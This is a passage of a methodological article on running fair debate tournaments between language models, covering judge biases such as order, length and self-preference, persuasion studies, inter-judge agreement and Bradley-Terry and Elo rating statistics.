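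The judge had not failed at its task, because it had been told to pick the stronger case and that it did not need to work out the correct answer. With almost no extra work, an organiser could also ask the judge which answer is correct. The tournament would then measure both debating strength and how often the debates led the judge to the correct answer.

### Memorised answers and weak judges

As described earlier, Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%. The trained model won 46 of 100 debates against the original, when equal models would each win half. Against DeepSeek, it won 16% of debates, compared with 17% for the original, a difference of one debate. Its success rate when attacking DeepSeek's answers was 6%, down from 12%, a difference of three debates out of 50.

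These drops are too small to show that the training made the model a worse debater. But the model gained 32 points on the exam without visibly improving in debate, which is what an organiser worried about contamination would hope for.

The debate format resists contamination partly because it doesn't test whether a model can find the answer. The defender is given the official answer, so having memorised it is no advantage. The attacker has to argue against that answer, so remembering it may even be a handicap. But a model that can work out the answer without having memorised it gets no credit for that either, except through the quality of its arguments.

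Cao and Zhao then had seven judges each run a tournament among the same four models. Six of the judges, including the model trained on the exam questions, produced the same ranking. The weaker judges separated the models less clearly. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the best debater won 233 of its 300 debates and the worst won 61. With the original Llama 3.1 8B as judge, the best won 167 and the worst won 127. The top two were only five wins apart under Llama, so their order could easily have been reversed.

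The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, and each time the software gave the win to the defender. Because every model defended equally often, all four finished with between 149 and 151 wins. Totals this close are a sign that the judge isn't working. If the models hadn't swapped sides, the same fault could have produced a convincing but meaningless ranking.

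### Opponents who don't push hard enough

A model's debate record also depends on its opponents. A false claim doesn't hurt the record if nobody notices it, so the strongest model in a tournament, which faces only weaker opponents, gets the least thorough test.

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) studied this problem in "multi-agent debate", the format without a judge that the first section set aside. Models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, criticise one another's answers and then revise their own. In one group of four models, the much smaller Qwen3 Coder overtook Mistral Large after several rounds. Pecher doesn't conclude that Qwen3 Coder is the better model, because it could learn from Mistral Large, which had no critic stronger than itself. In groups of four copies of the same model, the criticism brought no improvement.

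Pecher concludes that debate doesn't automatically put enough pressure on a model to measure it accurately, and proposes testing every model against the same eight critics, chosen from several developers and ranging from very small to very large. Pecher tried this on five models, using 100 questions and three runs. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

| Model | Before criticism | After three rounds |
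|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 50.7 | 78.3 |
| Gemma3 12B | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| Gemma3 27B | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| Nemotron Nano3 12B | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama3 1B | 10.3 | 22.3 |

The smallest Gemma model started 22 points behind the largest and finished four points ahead. Pecher considers the later score a better measure of a model's strength because it reflects how well the model corrects its mistakes. But a model could also improve by adopting whatever answer most of its critics favour, since the panel includes models as strong as DeepSeek V3. The later score could therefore rank a model that gives in easily above one that relies on its own reasoning. Having the panel sometimes argue for wrong answers would help distinguish them. The final four-point difference could also be chance, because the largest model's score varied by about that much between runs.

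A fixed panel is still a good idea for judged debates, because every new model then faces the same opponents. Organisers should also report how the leading models did against one another, since wins over much weaker opponents show little about which leading model is best.

### Tournaments on open motions

Moniri and colleagues had nine models debate their 25 open topics, with GPT-4 as judge. Each debate had four rounds, and a model had to win both the original debate and the swapped one to win the topic. GPT-4 also competed and beat every other model. It won 24 topics to none against the smallest Llama model and 13 to none against the runner-up, Llama-3-70b.

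About half of the topics ended in a draw. A draw can mean that the models were equally good, that one side was easier to argue, or that the judge favoured one speaking position. The design can't separate the last two because the first speaker always took the same side, so each swap changed both the side and the order. Separating them would take four debates per topic.

The researchers also had each model debate itself, which gives an idea of how much of the result is luck. GPT-3.5 "beat" itself on five of the 25 topics. That makes some of the closer results meaningless, such as Llama-2-70b's 2–1 win over Mixtral and its 1–2 loss to GPT-3.5. Any organiser can easily add self-debates as a check.

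The final ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The normalised Kendall tau distance, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, was 0.083, or three of the 36 pairs among nine models. However, most of the pairs were easy to order because the contestants ranged from small open models to GPT-4.

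Three student volunteers also judged 50 debates between two Llama models, and their verdicts matched GPT-4's 81% of the time. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3-70b as judge and reran one model's debates, that model had the same result against seven of its eight opponents.

Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that a weak judge may reward a model for seeming factual instead of being factual. They argue that this matters less for everyday chatbots, because users look for persuasiveness when they choose one. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking as a guide to what people like, but it is much less reassuring for anyone choosing a model to give medical or legal advice.

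A larger tournament can't have every pair debate every topic. Suppose 35 models play 1,750 side-swapped matchups. Each model plays 100 matchups, but there are 595 possible pairs, so each pair meets fewer than three times on average. A win rate from 100 matchups has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The ratings combine results against all opponents, but it may still be impossible to tell which of two models a few places apart is better.

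An organiser with several judges can also check how often they agree, but ties make a big difference to the figure. Suppose two judges give the same verdict in 60% of all matchups, and in 85% of those where both name a winner. They pick opposite winners in at most about 11% of matchups, and one or both call a tie in at least 29%. In most of their disagreements, one judge calls a tie and the other names a winner. That is reassuring for lopsided matches but less so for close ones, where the choice between a tie and a narrow win can determine the ranking.

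Judges can also agree because they share the same tastes. If they all prefer confident, well-organised speeches, they will agree on the winner whether or not the speeches are accurate.

### Comparing debate with general ability

Comparing debate results with a broad index of ability is one way to find out what debate measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. These were its estimates for six models released by June 2026.

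| Model | Index | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 154.6–165.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 153.5–163.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 154.9 | 152.2–162.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.4 | 150.3–160.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |

All six intervals overlap. If a debate tournament put Claude Sonnet 4.6 above GPT-5.5, Sonnet could be better at arguing than its general ability suggests, or the difference could be noise in either ranking. The index is too imprecise to order models this close together, but it is more useful for models whose scores are further apart. It gives the November 2024 version of GPT-4o a score of 129, so a tournament that put GPT-4o level with these six models would clearly be measuring something other than general ability.

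Agreement with the index is hard to interpret too. Stronger models tend to know more, reason better and write better, so a judge who looked only at writing style might produce much the same ranking as one who checked every fact. An organiser can learn more from models that do much better or worse in debate than their index score predicts, by having human judges or models from other developers judge those debates again. If the difference disappears, it probably came from the original judge's taste, but if it remains, the model may really be better or worse at debating.

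### Debating against people

IBM spent years building Project Debater, an AI system that could argue aloud with people. *This AI has been debating real humans* (Kelleher, 2018) covers its first public debates. According to Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, the system could search more than 400 million newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages in the time it takes to drink a cup of coffee.

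In 2019 Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a former finalist at the world universities championship, on whether governments should subsidise preschool. Hot Air's *Humans defeat AI in debate. For now* (2021) reports that each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave a four-minute opening, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute closing statement. Project Debater fluently presented a large amount of research in favour of subsidies. Natarajan relied more on principle, arguing that money spent on preschool can't go to other good causes, and he won.

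Language models have since caught up with experienced debaters, at least in writing. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns. Five raters read the anonymised transcript, chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 by average score.

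The win rate matches winning 256 of 500 individual verdicts. Raters of the same debate probably tended to agree, so the margin of error could be as much as ten points. The model may therefore have been somewhat better or worse than its opponents. The sixth-place ranking is also approximate because each person took part in only about five debates.

The raters generally scored the model higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but scored the two equally on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were. The model did not win clearly more than half of its debates, so its better presentation apparently earned it few extra wins, at least with these raters. In Moniri and colleagues' tournament, by contrast, GPT-4 most often gave clarity and coherence as the reasons for its verdicts. Those may not be its real reasons, but a polished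 debater might do better with a model as judge than with people.

Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024 and was already old when the study came out in May 2026. A newer model would probably have won more often.

### Winning by saying more

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted privately by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The chats were not debates, since nobody argued for the other side.

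The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated, but the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more.

The AI systems also wrote far more, averaging 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A second experiment limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed. Its advantage over debaters who had since had about eight hours of coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of under two points. The AI also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

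Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations across a small number of groups, so they don't prove that making more claims makes a persuader more convincing. The people in the chats had trouble telling true claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

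Stating a falsehood usually takes fewer words than refuting it, so a debater can make more false claims than an opponent with the same word limit can properly answer. A tournament with long speeches may therefore reward models that make many claims, some of them false. Shorter speeches would reduce this advantage. Organisers can also have someone check a sample of the claims and report accuracy next to the win rate.

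### Telling ability from persuasion

A debate win probably reflects general ability, debating skill and the judge's taste. It is strongest as evidence of general ability when the models differ widely in ability. Cao and Zhao's rankings mostly followed exam accuracy, and Moniri and colleagues' were close to those of Chatbot Arena, where human voters also favor persuasive answers. Among models of similar ability, debating skill and the judge's taste can easily decide the order.

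Sometimes an organiser wants to measure how persuasive a model is. Winning debates is a sensible test for a model that will help students practise debating, but skill at defending wrong answers is a reason for caution in one that will summarise medical research.

Swapping sides gives both models the same opportunities, but it doesn't stop a judge from rewarding the wrong qualities, such as style. A model that writes fluent, confident speeches will do so on both sides of a motion, so a judge who likes that style will favour it both times.

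Organisers can test a model's understanding separately from its persuasiveness. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) describes a design in which models debate people under formal rules, and the researchers measure how much the debates change people's beliefs. The models then evaluate debates held under the same rules. A model that evaluates the arguments badly has a poor grasp of what makes an argument sound, even if it changed many minds.

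A more direct test would use the same models and judges for both open motions and questions with known answers. Suppose two models each win 70% of their debates on open motions. On the known-answer questions, the first wins 90% of its debates when it argues for the right answer and 40% when it argues for the wrong one, while the second wins 72% and 68%. Their average win rates on these questions are similar, at 65% and 70%, but the second model wins nearly as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Its success on open motions is therefore much weaker evidence that its arguments there are sound.

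## Choosing and checking model judges

Even without an answer key, an organiser can check whether a judge's verdict depends on things that shouldn't matter, such as which side's speeches the judge read first.

### People, one model or a panel

Human judges are expensive. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 to judge one debate, about 15 minutes' work. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had models compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, at a cost of $0.001 to $0.015 a pair. The table applies these prices to the eleven-model tournament of 5,500 debates described earlier.

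| Judge | Cost per debate | Cost of 5,500 debates |
|---|---|---|
| One paid reader | $4.50 | $24,750 |
| One model, both orders | $0.001–0.015 | $5.50–82.50 |
| Three models, both orders | $0.003–0.045 | $16.50–247.50 |

Debates are longer than chatbot answers, so model judges would cost more than this. Even at 20 times the price, the panel would cost no more than $4,950.

People aren't very consistent either. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers and gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of them. A single human verdict on a debate is therefore noisy, and collecting several multiplies the cost. A model can judge the same debate twice with no memory of the first reading, which makes its inconsistencies easy to measure.

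The main advantage of human judges is that they are independent of the contestants. A model judge may share a developer or training data with one of them, and a panel of models from several developers only partly solves this. A reasonable compromise is to have models judge every debate and have people judge a random sample, plus any debates the models disagree on.

### How closely models match human raters

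*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people as judges of 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each. The speeches and human ratings came from IBM's work on Project Debater. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and six automatic systems produced the rest, in some cases by combining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

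The researchers first replaced one person in each pair of raters with a model and measured how well the pair agreed. Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly exceeded that level of agreement. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the ranking from the average human scores. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters generally did badly, but above that size a stronger model wasn't always a better judge. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, agreed with individual raters better than GPT-4o did, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than its general ability would suggest.

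The stronger models also gave lower scores overall than people did and separated good speeches from bad ones more sharply. The largest Qwen model gave the experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but it scored speeches by GPT-2, a primitive 2019 language model, at about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. One of those speeches argued for taxing fuel "in order to recoup the cost of fuel", so the model's low scores may be more sensible. But if a panel averages its scores, the judge whose scores vary most has the most influence. Asking each judge to name a winner avoids this.

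Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topics. All five model judges, including those from other developers, rated these above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 argues better than experts. The experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, with false starts and repeated words, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs. The judges had also done well on a set in which the machine-made speeches were mostly much worse than the human ones, but that doesn't show that they can compare a polished machine speech with a good but untidy human one.

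All the speeches were openings, so the study didn't test whether a judge can follow a rebuttal or notice that a debater has ignored one.

### Order of presentation

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a change in the judge's preference when two texts swap places. Flips are common. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), between 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and 76% (a small Llama model) of verdicts were inconsistent. Awuni and colleagues found that 55% of verdicts reversed across four open models, and that 79% reversed for Gemma 2.

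The direction of the bias varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

The layout of the prompt may explain some of this. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with a news article placed either before or after two summaries of it. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. An organiser therefore has to test the judge with the exact prompt the tournament will use.

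Soumik found almost no order bias in five models and concluded that newer models have largely overcome it. But the test used pairs of identical answers and let the judge call a tie. Identical texts are easy to recognise, so the result doesn't show what a judge will do with two different speeches that are about equally good.

In debates, organisers can swap the order of the speeches in a transcript only if the debaters spoke simultaneously. If each speech replies to the one before, the reversed transcript makes no sense, so they have to run a new debate with the other model speaking first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that the second speaker won far more than half of such debates in five of six pairings. Some of that advantage is probably genuine, because the second speaker can answer everything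 the first says.

### A hundred debates judged twice

Suppose models A and B hold 100 simultaneous debates, and a judge reads each transcript twice, once with A first and once with B first. The verdict changes with the order in 30 debates.

| The judge's two verdicts | Debates |
|---|---|
| A wins both times | 45 |
| B wins both times | 25 |
| The side shown first wins both times | 24 |
| The side shown second wins both times | 6 |

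If the organisers had always shown A first, A would have won 69 debates (45 + 24), compared with 51 (45 + 6) if they had always shown B first. The display order, which has nothing to do with debating, could therefore make A's lead look very large or negligible.

Thirty flips in 100 debates don't prove order bias on their own, because a judge that gave its usual verdict 82% of the time and erred at random otherwise, regardless of order, would flip about that often. But those flips would go about equally in both directions, and a split as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur only about once in 700 tries. If random error produced six flips in each direction, order bias accounts for the other 18. The organisers can measure random error directly by running the judge twice in the same order.

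The overall share of wins for the side shown first is a poor test of whether order affects a judge's verdicts. Here that side won 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%, which looks like a mild bias. If 15 of the 30 flips had favored the side shown first and 15 the side shown second, the share would have been exactly 50%, even though the judge would still have contradicted itself in 30 debates.

The 70 consistent verdicts remain usable. A won 64% of them, and a lead that large would occur about 2% of the time if the two models were equal. Soumik's rule counts each flip as a tie, which gives A 60 points out of 100. Organisers should report the flips along with either figure, because omitting them makes the judge look more decisive than it was.

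To prevent flips, Zarei and colleagues had the judge assess separate qualities such as coherence, write an analysis before giving a verdict, and call a tie if it saw no difference. Together, these changes reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44 to 65%. But the judge called so many ties that it named the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29% of comparisons. When a simpler prompt asked for an overall preference, offering a tie made verdicts less consistent in six of eight cases.

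Order can still bias a model judge that scores each speech separately, because the order of the options in the scoring instructions also affects its scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that balancing this order changed the top-ranked answer in 21 to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge.

### Length and formatting

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong, for example because it is biased toward longer speeches. When Zarei and colleagues' judges compared summaries of uncontrolled length, the longer one won 74% of the time, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of those wins may have been fair, since a longer summary can include more facts. After the researchers held every summary to a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57% of the time.

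Soumik tested the preference more directly by pairing answers with expanded versions almost three times as long. A fair judge should have called each of these pairs a tie. Soumik also paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, the formatting chatbots use for headings and lists. Each figure below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version.

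| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting affected most of these judges more than length did. Two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time.

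To check a judge for length bias, organisers can pad one side's speeches with repetition and see whether the verdict changes. The remedy is a word limit, but models often miss a limit that is set only in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues found that only 60% of GPT-OSS-120B's first drafts, and 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's, came within 10% of the target length. They used a program that counted the words and sent each draft back until it fitted. A program can also strip out formatting before the judge reads the speeches.

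### Judges related to a contestant

If a Qwen judge often picks Qwen's answers, it may be biased, or Qwen may have written the better answers. Awuni and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing how different judges treated the same contestant. Four families of open models answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. Each judge was a different model from the one that answered for its family. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting ties and verdicts that changed with the order as half a win.

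| Contestant | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did better with its own judge, by about 3 to 8 points. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's results for its own family with its results for other families, would have been misleading. It shows a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge, mostly because Qwen's answers were stronger and Yi's were weaker.

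Familiarity is one likely cause of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Each word of those answers was about twice as predictable to the judges as a word from another family's answers, and adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. The bias isn't universal, since Zarei and colleagues found no overall sign of it when GPT-OSS-120B judged its own summaries.

The average effect of 6.7 points is enough to change a close ranking, since the typical gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard, was about 1.1 points. The simplest remedy is to choose judges from developers with no model in the tournament. If that's impossible, organisers can exclude a judge's verdicts on debates that involve models related to it.

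### The judge's own opinion

Carro and colleagues ran debates on 145 questions of opinion, many of them moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. Four models debated each question in every pairing and from both sides. In the simultaneous debates, the judge read 24 transcripts per question and picked the same position in about 85% of them, whichever model argued for it. If the judge had tossed a coin for each transcript, its more common verdict would have come up about 58% of the time.

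Some positions are easier to defend, so this doesn't prove that the judge was following its own opinion. But it may explain why models in the study won more often when they argued for what they already believed, since Claude 3.5 Haiku may have shared many of those beliefs. When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those that contradicted the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

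*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested models with questions people disagree about, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Models that stayed neutral when answering directly usually picked a winner when judging two opposing answers. One argument can be better than another even when the question has no agreed answer, so picking a winner isn't necessarily bias.

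The researchers also conclude that debate judges keep their initial stance whichever models are debating. Their figures show only that each judge calls ties at a steady rate, 8 to 11% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 62 to 65% for Llama 3.1 8B. A judge could call ties at the same rate and still change its verdict on who won. The figures do show that the number of ties in a tournament depends largely on the choice of judge.

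To check for opinion bias, organisers can ask the judge for its view of each motion several times, in different words, before it reads any debates. They can then count how often it picks the side it already agreed with. If judges with opposite views each favour their own side, opinion is probably the cause, but if they all favour the same side, that side is probably easier to argue.

If a judge favours one side of a motion, having the models swap sides keeps that bias from favouring either model. But as with any lopsided motion, the two debates then do little to show which model is better. Organisers should replace such motions or use a judge with a different view.

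### Planting a flaw

A judge could pass all of these checks and still fail to follow the argument. *DebateFlow*, by shippy, offers a way to test for this without an answer key. Its software generates four-speech debates and can give one side a deliberate weakness, such as poor evidence, a gap in logic or a failure to answer an opponent's point. The judge then scores both sides on qualities including how well they dealt with each other's arguments.

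A side whose argument contains a flaw may still deserve to win if the rest of its case is stronger. A fairer test would therefore give the judge two versions of the same debate, one with the flaw and one without, and check whether that side scores lower in the flawed version.

### When 85% agreement means little

If two judges agree on 85 of 100 debates between a strong model and a weak one, they may agree only because the strong model usually wins, so their agreement alone doesn't show that they are reliable.

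| | Second judge picks the strong model | Second judge picks the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| First judge picks the strong model | 83 | 7 |
| First judge picks the weak model | 8 | 2 |

The first judge picks the strong model 90 times and the second picks it 91 times. If they chose at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.09 = 82.8% of debates. Cohen's kappa measures how far they do better than that:

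κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The judges agreed on 85% of the debates, and chance alone would have produced 82.8% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.828)/(1 − 0.828), or about 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. At least one judge picked the weak model in 17 debates, and the judges agreed on only two of those. If each model had won about half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

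A lower percentage of agreement can therefore be the better result. Soumik's best judge agreed with people on 71.0% of comparisons, and its kappa was as high as 0.549 because the verdicts were spread across wins for either side and ties. Zarei and colleagues' judges ranked the models similarly overall but agreed less on who won individual debates, with kappas of 0.29 to 0.52.

Kappa also depends on how the organisers record the verdicts. If they record whether the first or the second side won, and each model appears first half the time, each judge will pick the first side in about half the debates. Kappa is then about 0.70 for the same lopsided contest. Recording which model won avoids this. Kappa is also unreliable when one model wins nearly everything, so organisers should compare judges on debates between closely matched models.

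### Why a panel may not help

If three judges make different mistakes, a majority vote will correct many of them. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested this with 16 small open models that marked answers to mathematics, science and general questions as right or wrong. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was correct 89.55% of the time. The researchers then tried all ten possible three-model juries from the top five judges. The best jury was correct 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than Phi-4 alone.

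If the three members of that jury had made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been about 97% accurate. It was far less accurate because they mostly got the same answers wrong.

This result comes from models of up to 14 billion parameters that graded solutions as right or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer. It doesn't show how well a panel can judge the quality of a debate, which seems to take different skills. When the same models scored chatbot conversations for quality, Phi-4 fell from first place to ninth.

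Sternlicht and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, though only for opening speeches. They found that combining judges that already ranked speeches well brought no improvement, while combining three weaker judges helped slightly. A panel can still dilute one judge's preference for models from its own family, provided that the panel's members come from different families. Organisers can test a panel on debates that people have also judged, and drop any member whose removal doesn't lower the panel's agreement with the human judges.

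## Turning results into a fair ranking

A tournament with good motions and a reliable judge can still produce a misleading ranking. One model may have had far more time to think than another, or the organisers may have run too few matches to tell the models apart.

### Which conditions to make equal

Most leading models now have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. The voting site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, labels its entries with this setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for autumn 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort on one leaderboard, high on another and max on a third. If an organiser enters one model at max and another at medium, the contest compares the settings as much as the models.

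Extra reasoning also takes time, which can lose a model many tossups in a live match. The delay has no effect on the result if the organisers generate the model's answers beforehand, as they did for the GRACE matches.

A token limit can decide a debate if hidden reasoning counts towards it. Suppose each model has 2,000 tokens per turn. A model that uses 1,900 of them to reason has about 75 words left for its speech, while one that barely reasons can use nearly 20 times as many. A better rule limits the words in the speech and sets a separate budget for reasoning.

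A debater with access to search can cite evidence that an opponent without it can't look up. Search and other tools usually come in a harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. For this reason, Arena lists GPT-5.5 running in the Codex harness as a separate entry. An organiser can also favour one model by rewriting the debate prompt until that model argues well. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets each provider choose its own system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation). That avoids favouring one model, but the ranking then also measures how well each company writes prompts.

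The version of a model that competes may not be the one the public can use. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on Chatbot Arena. Simon Willison (2025) quotes the operators' explanation that this was an experimental version, customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators then added the public version. The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. In August 2026 Arena updated the scores of two image models to reflect their native service instead of fal.ai, an outside host.

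Price is the hardest condition to equalise because it depends on all the others. Suppose two models debate 100 times at each of three spending limits.

| Limit per debate | Model A wins | Model B wins |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 62 | 38 |
| $0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| $5.00 | 41 | 59 |

Which of two models ranks first can depend on the budget limit. Equal budgets keep the result from depending on who spends more. A system that drafts 50 speeches and submits the best will usually beat one that writes a single draft, but that result doesn't help a user who can't afford 50 drafts. However, any common limit suits some models better than others. Developers split text into tokens differently, so the same token limit can allow one model slightly more text than another. A model built to reason at length may also do badly under a limit that a terser model never reaches, even though its buyers wouldn't use it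 under that limit.

For a contest meant to help people choose a model, equal cost per match is the better default, because users have to pay for the model they choose. A contest meant to show what AI can do should let each system play at its best and publish what each one cost to run. If the organisers can afford to run the contest both ways and the ranking stays the same, the choice of budget doesn't matter.

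### When a model doesn't reply

Some debates go unfinished because a model refuses to argue a position, a safety filter blocks a speech, or the connection fails. How the organisers score these debates can change the winner. Suppose A and B have 100 debates scheduled and finish 85, of which A wins 40 and B wins 45. Of the other 15, B refused to speak in 12 and A returned an empty reply in three. If the organisers drop the unfinished debates, B wins 53% of the rest. If they count each one as a loss for the model that didn't speak, A wins 52 to 48.

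A network error isn't evidence about the model, so organisers should rerun the debate, with the same number of retries for everyone. If a reply is empty or garbled, they should allow one retry and then record a loss, since users would get the same reply. Blocked content should count against a product, because the filter is part of what people buy, but not against the underlying model.

Refusals are harder to score. A model that won't argue for a cruel policy may be behaving as its developer intended, and a loss would penalise it for that. The best solution is to ask every model beforehand whether it will argue both sides of each motion, and to drop any motion that a model refuses. If a model still refuses during the tournament, dropping only that debate would leave its side-swapped partner unbalanced, so organisers should either drop both debates or score the refusal as a loss. They have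 to choose which rule to use before they see the results.

### From win chances to ratings

Suppose A beats B in three matches out of four, so the odds are 3 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model expresses this by giving each contestant a strength, π, and setting

P(A beats B) = π_A/(π_A + π_B)

If B has a strength of 1, A has a strength of 3. If B also beats C twice as often as it loses, C has a strength of 0.5. The model then predicts that A will beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if they have never met.

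Most leaderboards convert strengths to the scale that Elo ratings use in chess, with R = 400 × log₁₀ π. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A leads B by 191 points and B leads C by 120, so A leads C by 311. Only the differences between ratings matter, so organisers can add the same number to every rating, for instance to make the average 1,000. A 64-point lead gives a winning chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−64/400)), or about 59%.

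A computer finds the strengths that make the record of wins and losses most likely. With these strengths, each contestant's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The calculation fails if one model has won every match, because a higher strength for that model would always fit the record better. It also fails if the contestants form two groups that never played each other, so two leagues of debaters need some matches between them before anyone can rank them on one scale.

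Elo is also the name of a way to update ratings after each match. The winner gains K × (1 − E) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where E is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K is a number the organisers choose, often 32. The order of the matches affects the result. Suppose K is 32, A and B start level, and A wins the first five matches, then loses the next five. B is the lower-rated player for most of its wins, so they earn more points in total than A's did, and B finishes 50 points ahead. Reversing the order would put A 50 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit to all ten matches rates them equal either way.

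Elo gives recent matches more influence, which makes sense for a chess player who is improving but little sense for a fixed version of a model, whose ability doesn't change during a tournament. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, list inconsistent rankings under Elo among the problems of comparing language models head to head. They tested several ranking methods and recommend choosing one according to the setting and the resources available. Chatbot Arena started with Elo and later switched to Bradley-Terry.

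### How many matches it takes

A 59% chance of winning is a useful advantage, but it takes many matches to distinguish from luck. After n matches without draws, the 95% interval around a win rate near one-half extends about 0.98/√n in each direction. That margin must be smaller than the nine-point advantage to exclude 50%, which takes about 116 matches.

That figure assumes the stronger model wins exactly its expected share. It will do worse than that about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. The organisers need about 235 matches for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage.

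| Rating lead | Chance of winning | Matches if the result is exactly as expected | Matches for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 49 | 98 |
| 64 | 59.1% | 116 | 235 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 745 | 1,519 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,640 | 9,478 |

Only decisive matches count towards the number needed, so if half the motions end in a draw, as they did in Moniri and colleagues' tournament, the organisers need twice as many motions. A Bradley-Terry fit also uses a model's matches against other opponents to rank it, so a large tournament needs fewer direct matches between each pair.

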